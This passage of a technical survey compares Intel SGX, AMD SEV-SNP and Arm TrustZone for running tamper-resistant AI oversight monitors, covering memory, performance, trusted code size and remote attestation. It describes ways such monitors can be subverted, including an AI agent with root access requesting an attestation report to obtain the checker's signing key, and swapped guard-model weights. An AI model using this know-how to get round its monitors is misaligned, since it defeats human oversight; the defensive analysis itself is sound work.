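SEV-SNP has no equivalent of the EPC. The hypervisor can assign almost any page of ordinary memory to a confidential virtual machine, so nearly all the installed memory can be protected. The main overhead is the RMP, which takes up 4 GB per terabyte, or 0.4 per cent. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Linux enables SEV-SNP only if the RMP covers all of the system's memory.

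A server with 4 TB therefore needs a 16 GB table, the size that *RMPocalypse* (2025) gives for a large cloud machine. The host must set aside this memory even if only one small virtual machine uses SEV-SNP, but the share is tiny compared with the quarter that client SGX loses.

The number of virtual machines has a separate limit, because each needs its own encryption key. AMD lists 15 keys for the first EPYC generation, 509 for a later one, and up to 1,006 for the EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 series. A provider would need at least five of these processors to give each of 5,000 small AI agents a rule checker in its own virtual machine, however little memory each checker used.

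On a TrustZone device, the firmware reserves secure memory at startup. Linux in the normal world cannot use this memory even when the secure world is idle, so device makers keep it small. The amount depends on the board, but configurations of OP-TEE, a widely used open-source operating system for the secure world, commonly reserve a few tens of megabytes, which OP-TEE shares with all its trusted applications.

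A device maker can reserve more secure memory if the device has enough to spare, but the address space controller supports only a limited number of regions. Arm's TZC-400, for example, has eight regions that the firmware can configure, plus a default region that covers everything else. This limit favours a few large blocks of secure memory over many scattered ones, and makes it hard to lend memory to the secure world temporarily.

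### Where the three example loads fit

| Load | Client SGX | Server SGX | SEV-SNP | TrustZone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, 4 MB | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Classifier, 100 MB | Slightly too large for a 96 MB EPC | Fits | Fits | Needs a larger reservation than usual |
| Guard model, 16 GB | Far too large | Fits if the configured EPC is large enough | Fits if the server has enough memory | Far too large for typical devices |

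The rule checker fits in the protected memory of every design, so memory capacity is no reason to prefer one over another. On client SGX, the checker takes up about 4 per cent of a 96 MB EPC and gets the strongest encryption of the four designs. Under SEV-SNP, the virtual machine needs far more memory for its operating system than for the checker.

The classifier is slightly too large for client SGX. Its weights alone exceed the 96 MB limit, and its code and intermediate results need memory too. It would fit on a platform that reserves 256 MB or on a Xeon E-2300. Otherwise, the developers could store each weight in four bits instead of eight, which halves the weights to 50 MB but may make the classifier less accurate. At that size, it might also fit on a TrustZone device if the maker is willing to enlarge the secure memory.

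Even compressed to four bits per weight, the guard model is too large for the EPC on client SGX. It needs 4 GB, more than 40 times what is available. On server SGX with a 64 GB EPC, three uncompressed copies would fit with some room for intermediate results. The weights of four copies would fill the whole EPC and leave no room for those results.

### Measured costs

**Paging.** When an enclave outgrows the EPC, the kernel must evict one page to make room for another, and the processor must encrypt the evicted page and verify the one being loaded. In *SGXGauge*, Kumar, Panda and Sarangi measured the slowdown on a Xeon E processor with 92 MB of usable EPC. They ran six programs they had adapted for SGX, each with three input sizes, inside and outside SGX. On average, the programs took 2.0 times as long inside SGX when the inputs fit in the EPC, 3.0 times as long near the limit, and 3.4 times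 as long above it.

Individual programs differed widely from these averages. A database join did especially badly because it repeatedly went through its whole table. A neural network behaves similarly, since it typically uses all its weights for every input. The kernel may already have evicted the first weights by the time the classifier needs them again. If the classifier is even slightly too large, it could therefore slow down more than the averages suggest.

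*Benchmarking the Second Generation of Intel SGX for Machine Learning Workloads* (Lutsch, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compares three neural networks running inside and outside an enclave on each of two SGX machines, a client with a Xeon E-2288G and a server with two Xeon Gold 6326 processors.

| Network | Size | Client SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with three layers | 2 MB | 18.1 microseconds per run | 13.7 microseconds per run |
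| Simplified AlexNet, for images | 80 MB | About 10 per cent slower than outside | About 3 per cent slower than outside |
| VGG19, for images | 1.4 GB | Nearly 5 times as long as outside | Negligible slowdown |

The smallest network needs only 5 to 7 microseconds outside an enclave, so the time spent entering and leaving the enclave makes up much of the total. The relative slowdown is large, but an extra 10 microseconds per command would hardly affect an AI agent. The delay from SGX is therefore unlikely to matter for the 4 MB rule checker unless the checker must handle a very large number of commands.

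AlexNet is the closest match to the 100 MB classifier, but unlike the classifier, it fits in the EPC of client SGX. VGG19 does not fit, so it needs paging and runs more slowly. On server SGX, VGG19 needs no paging and the slowdown almost disappears.

Lutsch and colleagues also ran VGG19 on multiple cores. With 16 cores on one processor, it ran 12.9 times as fast as on a single core inside an enclave, and 13.9 times as fast outside one. With 32 cores across both processors, the speedup was 17 times inside and 24.9 times outside. They suspect that the encrypted link between the processors and slower access to the other processor's memory explain the wider gap. A guard model on server SGX should therefore stay on one processor if possible.

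The later study of database queries by Lutsch and colleagues suggests that developers should discard old advice about SGX now that the old memory limit no longer applies. Using 16 threads, they joined a 100 MB table with a 400 MB table inside a server SGX enclave. An algorithm designed to avoid paging on client SGX handled 59 million rows per second, while a standard algorithm handled 758 million.

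The standard algorithm still ran much slower inside the enclave than outside. The researchers traced this to a side-channel defence that was active only inside. After they adapted the code, it reached 1,422 million rows per second, 4 per cent less than the 1,483 million it reached outside. A monitor built years ago for client SGX may thus run slowly on a new server because of its own workarounds.

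The first version of SGX fixed an enclave's memory layout at launch, so developers had to reserve enough for the worst case. A later extension, which Intel calls SGX2, lets an enclave add and remove pages as it runs. The name is easily confused with "SGXv2", which Lutsch and colleagues use for the newer server hardware.

Dhanraj and colleagues tested the extension with the library operating system Gramine. The extension cut loading times by 28 to 93 per cent, because the processor no longer had to prepare memory that the program might never use. But straightforward ways of using it made programs run up to 58 per cent slower, because the enclave needed extra switches to accept each new page. Creating a page on first use took about 30 microseconds, compared with 8 in an ordinary process. Removing a page required at least nine switches between the enclave, the program around it and the kernel.

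The researchers then optimised both Gramine and the kernel driver, which largely removed the slowdown. Without such work, adding the guard model's roughly 4 million pages of weights one by one, at 30 microseconds each, would take about two minutes at startup. This delay matters little for a monitor that runs for weeks, but more for one that restarts for each conversation.

**SEV-SNP.** *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) compared confidential virtual machines with ordinary ones on a 96-core EPYC 9654P. A virtual machine with 8 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory took about twice as long to start under SEV-SNP. With a newer kernel that prepared memory differently, it took more than three times as long, and the time grew with the amount of memory.

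Their other headline figures are worst cases across SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, which they tested on a separate machine:

- The first use of a piece of memory took up to 92 per cent longer, because the virtual machine has to accept each page.
- Programs that often sleep and wake took up to 431 per cent longer, because each sleep hands control to the hypervisor.
- Heavy network traffic ran up to 60 per cent slower. Devices cannot reach private memory, so the virtual machine has to copy all data through a shared buffer.

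The overhead of sleeping matters for oversight because a rule checker spends most of its time waiting for the next command. Misono and colleagues found that the virtual machine can reduce this overhead by repeatedly checking for work instead of sleeping, though this keeps a processor core busy. All three overheads affect the guard model less, because it incurs the overhead of first accessing its weights only once, computes for long stretches without pausing, and exchanges short texts over the network.

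**Language models.** The guard model is more than ten times the size of VGG19, so the near-zero slowdown on server SGX is only a rough guide to how much the guard model would slow down. Its speed before any slowdown depends mainly on how fast the server can read memory, because the processor must read all 16 GB of weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The Xeon server in the database study can read at most about 205 GB per second on each socket, which limits a single conversation to about 13 tokens per second. The EPYC machine has twelve faster memory modules. If each has its own channel, the limits are about 461 GB per second and 29 tokens per second.

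These ceilings apply with or without a TEE, and real speeds would be lower. They are tolerable for a guard model that answers with a single word such as "allow" or "block", since it can process many tokens of the incoming conversation at once. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict would delay the AI system it monitors, since 500 tokens of reasoning take 38 seconds at 13 tokens per second.

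A graphics processor would be much faster, and SEV-SNP can extend its protection to one. Misono and colleagues describe Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics processor with a confidential mode that works with SEV-SNP and TDX. The virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to the H100, and the host cannot read the H100's memory. All data between the virtual machine and the H100 still has to pass through a shared buffer in encrypted form, which slows programs that transfer a lot. The virtual machine would send the guard model's weights once, at startup, and after that mainly the text of each conversation.

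## How much code and firmware must be trusted

All these protections depend on code that could undo them. Microcode carries out the access checks, firmware sets up the encryption keys, and other software may run inside the TEE next to the monitor. This code and the hardware make up the trusted computing base (TCB). An auditor who accepts a signature from the rule checker relies on every part of the TCB.

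Researchers usually measure a TCB in lines of source code, but they count differently. *HasTEE* (2023), which describes a system for writing enclave programs in Haskell, puts Linux at 27.8 million lines, about the size of the whole source tree, including drivers for hardware that no single machine contains. Misono and colleagues counted only the files the compiler opened when they built a Linux 6.8 kernel for SEV-SNP, and got 2.3 million. Both counts are reasonable answers to different questions, but a comparison of two systems counted in these different ways could be wrong by a factor of twelve.

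### SGX

The lowest layer is the processor and its microcode, the built-in low-level code that carries out complex instructions such as EENTER. Intel does not publish the microcode, so nobody outside the company can count it. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), a paper on checking computations over encrypted data, says that SGX relies on a significant amount of microcode, but the paper's own count of the trusted computing base (TCB) treats microcode as part of the hardware.

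*CCX* (2026) provides the closest thing to an outside estimate of how much code SGX's instructions require. It describes a prototype that recreates them as firmware for Arm chips in 4,462 lines of new code. This count excludes a cryptographic library and other functions the firmware already had, and the prototype does not yet support remote attestation. The result suggests that SGX's basic logic is fairly compact, though Intel's microcode may be organised quite differently.

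Intel also supplies several enclaves. The quoting enclave signs attestation reports, and the provisioning enclave helps set up the key for those signatures. An auditor has to trust these enclaves because an attacker who stole the quoting enclave's key could produce a valid report for a fake rule checker. Neither enclave can read the real checker's memory, so a flaw in either would not by itself expose the checker's signing key.

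The next layer is the code inside the checker's own enclave. Suppose the developers write the rule checker in 5,000 lines. They would normally link it with parts of Intel's software development kit (SDK), which provides basic functions and the code for entering and leaving the enclave. *Binary Compatibility For SGX Enclaves* (2020) counts 110,848 lines for the SDK and 37,080 for Intel's platform software, which supports enclaves on the machine. A small enclave probably uses only a fraction of the SDK, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to the actual size of the checker's code.

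Many deployments run ordinary programs on a library operating system such as Gramine instead of using hand-written enclaves. According to *HasTEE*, Gramine adds 57,000 lines to the TCB. *Tyche* (2025) reports 14,900 lines, but only for the layer that connects Gramine to SGX. At 57,000 lines, Gramine would be more than eleven times the size of the rule checker it was meant to support. The enclave would also need a C standard library, such as glibc or musl, which Gramine loads when the program starts.

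*Occlum* (2020) describes Haven, an early library operating system, as having a huge TCB because it reused an older system's code. According to the paper, four later designs, including Gramine's predecessor, were written from scratch without the parts they did not need. *Binary Compatibility For SGX Enclaves* estimates that SGX frameworks in general contain between 100,000 and 1 million lines of code.

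This extra code matters because it is not isolated from the rest of the enclave. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (Kariuki, Dong et al., 2026) points out that SGX has no privilege levels inside an enclave, so a library operating system cannot reliably protect its secrets from a faulty application. For the same reason, a memory bug in Gramine, the C library or any other component could expose the rule checker's signing key, just as a bug in the checker could.

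With a library operating system, SGX still keeps the Linux kernel out of the TCB, but the advantage is smaller than the usual comparison suggests. *HasTEE* puts Linux at 27.8 million lines, almost 500 times the size of Gramine, but the kernel that Misono and colleagues built is only 40 times the size of Gramine. The second ratio is more realistic, though it still overstates Gramine's advantage if the program also needs a large C library.

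### SEV-SNP

Under SEV-SNP, the TCB includes everything that runs in the virtual machine at the monitor's privilege level or above, as well as AMD's hardware and firmware. Misono and colleagues measured the TCB's three main pieces of system software.

| Component | Source code | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 6.8 kernel | 2,307,000 lines | 13 MB |
| Guest firmware (OVMF), which starts the virtual machine | 206,000 lines | 4.0 MB |
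| SEV firmware on the AMD secure processor | 29,000 lines | 93 KB |

Together these come to about 2.5 million lines, 91 per cent of them in the kernel. The kernel and guest firmware figures count only the files used in a build with default settings. None of the figures includes user space, the ordinary programs and libraries that run on top of the kernel. A monitor on a standard Linux system would also have to trust the system services that run as root, because any of them could read its memory.

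The AMD secure processor is a small Arm core on the same chip as the main processor. It starts before the main cores and creates the encryption keys. *CCX* notes that it contains a separate operating system, which a count of the SEV firmware alone may not include. According to Asad and colleagues, a user must also trust that AMD has put no back doors into the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, and issues genuine certificates through its key service. They argue that SEV-SNP therefore concentrates trust in AMD instead of spreading it across many parties.

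The owner of a monitor cannot change AMD's part of the trusted code but can shrink the rest, most directly by using a smaller kernel. A rule checker needs a network connection, some cryptography and little else, so its developers can leave out most drivers and file systems. They could also replace Linux. Misono and colleagues mention Asterinas, an operating system written in the memory-safe language Rust that aims to run Linux programs with a minimal TCB, and Gramine-TDX, a version of Gramine for Intel's virtual machines. Kariuki and colleagues object that such minimal systems have compatibility problems, which would affect the guard model more than the rule checker.

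Another design keeps Linux but moves the monitor above it, to privilege level 0, where the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) runs. COCONUT-SVSM is an open-source version written in Rust. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) uses an SVSM to give each virtual machine its own virtual TPM that its kernel cannot tamper with. A virtual TPM is a software version of the security chip that records what a computer has started.

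The rule checker could run in the SVSM in the same way. The security of its signing key would then no longer depend on the 2.3 million lines of Linux, although Linux could still fail to deliver commands to the checker. But a bug in the checker would affect the most privileged software in the virtual machine, and every other service at level 0 would become part of the checker's TCB.

Kariuki and colleagues avoid this with TEEVISOR, a research system that extends COCONUT-SVSM. Its security monitor runs mainly at level 0, enclaves run at level 1, and Linux runs at level 2. TEEVISOR imitates SGX closely enough to run existing SGX programs without changes, so the hand-written rule checker could move from an Intel server to an AMD one. The extension adds 11,500 lines of trusted code, not counting COCONUT-SVSM itself. Its 3,000-line Linux driver is outside the TCB because it can only request operations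 that the security monitor checks.

On an EPYC 7313 server, entering an enclave under TEEVISOR took 9.7 microseconds and leaving it took 9.9. These delays would be negligible for a checker that handles one command at a time. Programs that mostly compute ran less than 5 per cent slower in an enclave than directly in the confidential virtual machine. For programs with heavy input and output, the slowdown depended on the library operating system. The MariaDB database lost about 12 per cent of its throughput with SCONE, but up to half with Gramine in its standard mode.

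TEEVISOR is a prototype, and Misono and colleagues found in 2024 that software support for privilege levels was still immature. On Azure, Microsoft places its own software at level 0, which lets customers run unmodified operating systems. Customers who want protection from Microsoft then have to trust Microsoft's code inside their virtual machines.

### TrustZone

A TrustZone device builds up its TCB as it starts. Execution begins in the boot ROM, which the chip maker fixes during manufacture. Each stage checks the next stage's signature before running it, until the monitor firmware and the trusted operating system are in place. The trusted operating system then checks each application it loads into the secure world. A flaw in any early stage can undermine all the later ones.

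The usual open-source monitor firmware is Trusted Firmware-A. *CCX* reports that it has about 593,000 lines of code, including 143,000 in a cryptographic library. The count probably covers the whole source tree, which supports many chips, so the code on any one device should be much smaller.

Estimates for the trusted operating system OP-TEE range even more widely. *Wink* (2022), which describes a secure messaging prototype, cuts OP-TEE down to 12,769 lines. Screen and input drivers and a cryptographic library bring the total for its secure world to 20,201. *SeCloak* (2020), which uses TrustZone to switch a phone's peripherals off reliably, reports just under 15,000 lines for a similar cut-down version, including drivers and libraries. But *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) counts 286,000 lines for OP-TEE, more than twenty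 times as many as the cut-down version in *Wink*.

The binary size explains most of this difference. In the 2022 study, those 286,000 lines produced a 244 KB binary, which is less than one byte per line, so most of the source cannot have ended up on the device.

The same study shows that the choice of measure can reverse a result. The smart-home system built for the study runs a web server in an SGX enclave and a gateway in TrustZone. The count was 43,000 trusted lines of code for the SGX part and 287,000 for the TrustZone part, almost seven times as many. But the SGX binary was 4.2 MB, about twelve times the size of the TrustZone binaries at 355 KB. The line counts leave out standard libraries, which probably make up much of the SGX binary. The web server and the gateway also do different jobs, so neither ratio compares the two technologies.

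The secure world's other applications are also part of the TCB, because only the trusted operating system separates them from the rule checker. A phone's owner usually cannot inspect or even list them. The device maker chooses them and controls their signing keys. *Wink* reports that only device vendors can put code into the secure world of commercial phones, so its developers had to use a development board.

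An overseer must also trust the maker, because the maker could sign a rule checker that approves every command. Reading all of OP-TEE's source code would not protect an auditor from this.

The counts are smaller on microcontrollers. *MicroHasTEE* (2026) describes a system for programming the secure half of a Cortex-M chip, consisting of 4,548 lines of purpose-written code and a 13,258-line standard library. It states that these figures omit the compiler, the C library, the linker and the assembler, although an error in any of them could break the protection. Most published TCB counts also omit the compiler, usually without mention.

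### The rule checker in all three

The table adds up the published counts for the code the rule checker would have to trust, apart from its own 5,000 lines. No row is complete, and all leave out the processor's hardware and microcode.

| Deployment | Counted lines | How the count was made | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, hand-written | Up to 148,000 | Intel's SDK and platform software; the checker needs only part of the SDK | None that is large |
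| SGX with Gramine | 94,000 | Gramine and Intel's platform software | C library |
| SEV-SNP with standard Linux | 2,542,000 | Built files for the kernel and guest firmware; published source for the SEV firmware | User space |
| SEV-SNP with TEEVISOR | 40,500 | SEV firmware and the new trusted code | COCONUT-SVSM; enclaves used for attestation |
| TrustZone with OP-TEE | 879,000 | Source of Trusted Firmware-A and OP-TEE, most of it unused on any one device | Boot ROM; other trusted applications |

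The numbers cannot simply be ranked, because they cover different things. The hand-written SGX checker looks larger than the Gramine version only because the first row includes all of Intel's SDK. TEEVISOR has the lowest figure partly because the count excludes what it is built on.

SEV-SNP with standard Linux has by far the largest TCB, even allowing for the different counting methods. Its total is almost three times that of TrustZone, although the kernel count includes only files that the build used and the TrustZone count includes a great deal of unused source. Counting both the same way would widen the gap. The Linux kernel binary is also much larger than OP-TEE's, at 13 MB compared with 244 KB. Many large trusted applications on a TrustZone device could narrow the gap, but they would have to add more than a million lines to close it.

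Line counts do not show whether SGX or TrustZone needs less trusted code. A cut-down TrustZone secure world of 20,000 lines is smaller than Gramine, but that count excludes the monitor firmware beneath the secure world. SGX has no such firmware layer, but its microcode is of unknown size.

### Whether less code is safer

The usual argument for a small trusted computing base (TCB) is that more code contains more bugs. A small TCB can also be checked thoroughly. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023), a study of hypervisors for machines that combine safety-critical and ordinary software, concludes that large code bases are impractical to certify for technical and economic reasons. The smallest hypervisor it measured has about 8,400 lines of code.

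A team could review the 5,000-line rule checker line by line, and perhaps prove mathematically that it signs only permitted commands, but could not do either for Linux. Komodo, a research system for TrustZone, replaces the monitor firmware with a minimal version that its developers formally verified. *CCX* argues that this minimal monitor is hard to use in practice, because other parts of an Arm device rely on the monitor for services such as power management.

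However, a small amount of privileged code can contain many of the bugs, so size is a poor guide to where they are. Misono and colleagues collected 58 vulnerabilities in AMD's SEV family and Intel TDX published up to June 2024, and 31 of them were in vendor firmware. For SEV-SNP, firmware accounted for 17 of the 18 software bugs that let a host attack a virtual machine, although the SEV firmware makes up only about 1 per cent of the counted code. The search exaggerates this contrast because it looked for entries that mention SEV, SNP or TDX, and so missed ordinary Linux bugs.

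Outsiders also need to be able to inspect the code. Intel's microcode is closed. AMD has published source code for its SEV firmware, but the version Misono and colleagues counted was slightly older than the binary they measured, and they had only limited access to the source and build tools. Published source code is much less useful to an auditor if nobody can rebuild it and confirm that it matches what the chip runs.

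*CCX* argues that attacks on microcode are rare, while monitor firmware on Arm chips is larger and a more frequent target. This is some evidence in SGX's favour, though researchers may find fewer flaws in microcode because they cannot read it. But developers can add new defences to firmware more easily than to microcode.

The developers of a small enclave must also secure the boundary they design between it and the rest of the program. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (Ait Messaoud, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) describes how the trusted and untrusted parts of an SGX program call each other's functions. The host controls the untrusted part, so any value passed from there into the enclave may be malicious.

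If the untrusted program tells the rule checker where to write its signature, a hostile host could give an address inside the enclave. A checker that doesn't test the address could then overwrite its own list of forbidden commands. A single missing line can cause this mistake, and a line count would not reveal it. Teams that split a program by hand have to find such mistakes themselves, often with few outside reviewers.

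A library operating system takes over much of this work, and each fix benefits all its users. But it can contain the same kind of mistake. *SIGY* (2024) found that Gramine, a library operating system, accepted some notifications from the host operating system without checking that they were genuine.

### The case for protecting a whole machine

With a confidential virtual machine, developers don't have to design a boundary for each program. The main interface to the host is between the guest kernel and the hypervisor. It is the same for every customer, so companies and researchers can test it together and all benefit from the fixes. The monitor's owner can also install ordinary Linux security updates instead of maintaining a special version of the program.

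A malicious host can still use this interface to supply false startup data, device responses, interrupts and results for certain processor instructions. Linux developers originally wrote the kernel to trust its hardware. Of the 58 vulnerabilities that Misono and colleagues collected, 22 came from a failure to validate input properly. They add that the kernel's complexity makes it hard to get hardening changes accepted into the main version of Linux.

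*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested language models in both SGX and Intel TDX, which protects whole virtual machines as SEV-SNP does. TDX was considerably easier to use, especially for complex workloads, because standard AI software could run on an ordinary Ubuntu system. But users had to trust the whole operating system and its services, and they had to set up disk encryption themselves. On SGX, Gramine can protect files automatically.

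The guard model can hardly have a small TCB, because the software that runs language models is large and all of it has to be inside the TEE, whether the boundary surrounds a process or a virtual machine. Removing the Linux kernel would help, but the remaining TCB would still be too large to review line by line. Developers may achieve more by limiting what an attacker can reach. If the virtual machine accepts only encrypted text on a single network port and has few devices, much of the kernel's code will never process hostile input, even though it remains in the TCB.

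The rule checker is small enough for the opposite approach, a hand-written enclave or, in SEV-SNP, a service that runs with more privilege than the guest kernel. Either would remove millions of lines from the checker's TCB, but the team would have to get a few hundred lines of boundary code right. The checker takes in one command and returns one signature, so a careful team could test every path across that boundary.

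## How a remote party checks what is running

Remote attestation lets an auditor confirm which rule checker a company runs, and withhold something the checker needs until they have verified the evidence. In the example below, the auditor withholds a signing key and sends it only to a checker that passes every test. The AI system's tools accept only commands signed with this key.

### One exchange from start to finish

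1. The auditor's computer, the verifier, sends the checker a new random number of 32 bytes.
2. The checker generates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key there. It joins the random number to a 32-byte hash of the public key.
3. The checker passes these 64 bytes to the hardware and asks for evidence. The hardware adds the measurement, the firmware version and the debug setting, and signs everything together.
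4. The checker sends the evidence and its public key to the verifier over the operator's network. The operator can discard the evidence, but any change to it would break the signature.
5. The verifier runs the checks in the table below.
6. If all of them pass, the verifier encrypts the signing key with the checker's public key and sends it. Only the checker has the private key that opens it.

| Check | What the operator could do without it |
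|---|---|
| Signature and certificate chain | Make up the evidence |
| Random number | Replay evidence from before he replaced the checker |
| Hash of the public key | Substitute his own public key and receive the signing key |
| Measurement | Run a checker that approves everything |
| Firmware version | Use old firmware with a known hole |
| Debug setting | Run the right checker in debug mode and read the key from its memory |

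An operator can still start a modified checker and send it commands, but the checker never receives the key, so the tools ignore its approvals.

### SGX

As the kernel loads an enclave, the processor measures it page by page, producing a 32-byte hash called MRENCLAVE. The hash changes even if the kernel only loads the rule checker's pages in a different order or makes the rule list writable. It records each page's position relative to the start of the enclave, so the same file gives the same hash on every machine.

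The kernel can also add a page without hashing its contents, which is useful for empty working memory. Skipping the hash changes MRENCLAVE, so the kernel cannot do this secretly. But an auditor reviewing the build should confirm that no code or rules sit on such pages.

The enclave first obtains a local report, which only another enclave on the same processor can check. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The EREPORT instruction collects the enclave's identity, its settings and the program's own data, then adds a message authentication code, a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute or check. Intel's quoting enclave derives that key, checks the tag and replaces it with a digital signature that anyone can verify. The signed report is called a quote.

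The verifier then must link the quote's signature to Intel. In Intel's current scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), the quoting enclave generates its own signing key. Another Intel enclave certifies that key with a second key, which the processor derives from its built-in secrets and its current security version. Intel issues a certificate for the second key, and an intermediate certificate links that certificate to Intel's root certificate.

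The verifier also needs Intel's revocation lists and a signed list of the security versions that Intel considers current. It can store all of these locally, so an auditor can run a verifier without asking Intel about each quote.

Intel's older scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), concealed which processor had signed an attestation. Each processor belonged to a group, and the verifier checked the signature against the group's public key. Most verifiers relied on an online service that Intel closed in April 2025. Auditors have therefore lost the standard way, through Intel, to check remotely what is running on client processors that support only EPID, although client SGX has the strongest memory encryption of the designs compared here.

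### SEV-SNP

The AMD secure processor measures a virtual machine while the hypervisor loads it. For each page, the processor builds a record containing the previous hash, a hash of the page's contents, the page's address and type, and the permissions of the four privilege levels. It then hashes the record, and the hash of the last record is the 48-byte launch digest. Because each hash depends on the one before it, the digest changes if the hypervisor alters a byte, moves a page or loads the same pages in a different order.

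According to Asad and colleagues, a typical launch digest covers the guest firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial RAM disk (a small file system that Linux uses while starting), the kernel command line and the initial state of the processor's registers.

Once the virtual machine is running, it can request an attestation report at any time. The request travels to the AMD secure processor in encrypted form, so the hypervisor cannot change it. The report is about 1 KB long. These are the fields that matter most for the rule checker:

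| Field | Contents | What the verifier should require |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | Launch digest | The value the auditor computed |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes chosen by the virtual machine | The random number and the hash of the public key |
| POLICY | Settings fixed at launch | Debug mode off |
| VMPL | Privilege level that requested the report | The checker's own level |
| REPORTED_TCB | Firmware version tied to the signing key | At least the auditor's minimum |
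| PLATFORM_INFO | State of the machine, such as whether it has checked its memory for duplicate addresses | Check completed |
| CHIP_ID | Identity of the processor | Optionally, a processor on the auditor's list |

The VMPL field is easy to overlook. Suppose the rule checker runs at level 0 and an AI agent has root access to the Linux system at level 2 of the same virtual machine. The agent can also request a report. AMD's hardware will sign it, and the launch digest will be correct because both levels belong to the same virtual machine. If the agent puts its own public key in REPORT_DATA, a verifier that ignores the VMPL field will send the agent the signing key.

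The agent cannot claim to be at level 0. Each level has its own key for communicating with the AMD secure processor, and the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) erases its copy of the level 0 key from the shared startup page before Linux can read it.

The AMD secure processor normally signs attestation reports with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It derives this key from secrets in the chip and from the firmware version, so the key is different on every chip and changes with each firmware update. An attacker who obtains the key for one version cannot calculate the key for another. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate AMD key, which signs the VCEK's certificate.

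The verifier can download these certificates from AMD, but it should keep its own trusted copy of the root certificate. Otherwise, someone who controls the network could supply a false root along with a false chain.

Cloud providers that do not want customers to identify individual processors can use the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead of the VCEK. AMD issues the VLEK to a provider, and it leaves out the chip's identity. Both keys give an ordinary customer the same assurance, but an auditor who wants to know that the checker runs on a particular machine, such as one in a locked and inspected rack, needs the VCEK.

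### What the launch measurement leaves out

The launch digest does not cover anything the virtual machine loads after it starts, such as programs on its disk or files from the network. The guard model's 16 GB of weights would normally be on a disk. An operator could leave the kernel unchanged, replace the weights with those of a model that labels everything harmless, and still present a correct launch digest.

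To use dm-verity, a Linux feature for read-only disks, developers divide the disk into 4 KB blocks and hash each one. They then hash the hashes in groups until one root hash remains. They put the root hash on the kernel command line, which the launch digest covers. The kernel checks each block it reads against the tree of hashes, so an altered model weight causes a read error.

For the guard model, this means about 4 million blocks. Each 4 KB block of the tree holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so four levels lead up to the root. The tree takes up about 126 MB, less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. On SGX, Gramine solves the same problem with a list of trusted files and their hashes, which forms part of the enclave's measurement.

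A disk that the monitor writes to, such as one with a log of refused requests, cannot have a fixed hash. The virtual machine can encrypt it with a key that the verifier releases after attestation. The host can still replace the whole disk with an older copy, so the monitor needs an outside record of the last entry in its log.

The security company Trail of Bits found such a gap in a pre-launch audit of Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp in confidential virtual machines. The virtual machine loaded a configuration file after the measurement, and the host could use a setting in that file to make Linux load extra code into a protected program without changing the launch digest. Meta fixed this by accepting only settings on a strict list.

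### Deciding what to accept

A hash is only useful if the auditor knows which software it belongs to. The auditor can review the rule checker's source code, build it and calculate the expected hash. But this build must match the company's byte for byte, because a different timestamp or library version changes the hash even if the checker behaves identically.

Checking what is running becomes harder when a cloud provider adds its own software, as Microsoft does at level 0 on Azure. A customer can see a hash that covers that software but needs the source code, or at least a published reference value, to interpret the hash. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI wants providers to let customers attest the entire TCB.

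Every update to the rule checker changes its measurement, so a verifier that checks for the exact code needs a new expected value each time. An SGX quote also contains a version number and MRSIGNER, a hash of the developer's public key. The verifier can use these instead to accept every enclave from that developer above a certain version.

SEV-SNP has a similar option, the identity block. The virtual machine's owner signs the expected launch digest in advance, and the AMD secure processor does not complete the launch if the actual digest differs. Reports then contain a hash of the owner's key, which the verifier can compare with a list of approved signers.

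Both options suit a company that checks its own servers, but under outside oversight they let whoever holds the signing key replace the monitor. If the AI company signs the rule checker, it can also sign a version that approves everything, and a verifier that checks only the signer will accept it. The auditor should therefore require exact measurements or hold the key that signs new versions.

When researchers find a flaw in a processor's firmware or microcode, the manufacturer has to restore trust in machines already in use, a process Intel calls trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. Intel releases an update that raises the processor's security version, issues certificates for the new version, and later marks the old version as out of date in its signed list. The verifier can then tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones.

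Operators need time to install updates, so an old version still counts as current for a period after a flaw in it becomes known. According to a timeline on the site Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX machines still had trusted status months after researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak and SGX.Fail in 2022.

AMD's reports contain several firmware version numbers. CURRENT_TCB is the version that is running, while REPORTED_TCB is the version from which the chip derived its signing key. REPORTED_TCB can lag behind CURRENT_TCB after an update because AMD needs time to provide new certificates. COMMITTED_TCB is the lowest version to which the machine can roll back. The host can choose any version above that minimum, including one with a known flaw, so the verifier needs to set its own minimum. Newer reports also list which fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now.

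The verifier should compare the version in the report with the one in AMD's certificate. Compromised old firmware could write a newer version number into a report, but it does not have the newer version's key. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system had relied on the version number in the report instead of the one in the certificate.

If the auditor raises the minimum accepted version on the day of a security advisory, monitors on unpatched machines cannot get their keys after a restart, and the AI systems they approve will stop. If the auditor waits for months, an operator can deliberately keep running the flawed version. Agreeing in advance on a fixed deadline after each advisory would at least prevent the operator from choosing the delay.

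### TrustZone

The base architecture of TrustZone has no remote attestation. Signature checks at startup keep unauthorised software off the device but do not give a remote party evidence of what is running. Ménétrey and colleagues explain that, to add attestation, a device needs a secret that only the secure world can use, a good source of random numbers, and a secure startup process. The secure world can then measure software and sign the result.

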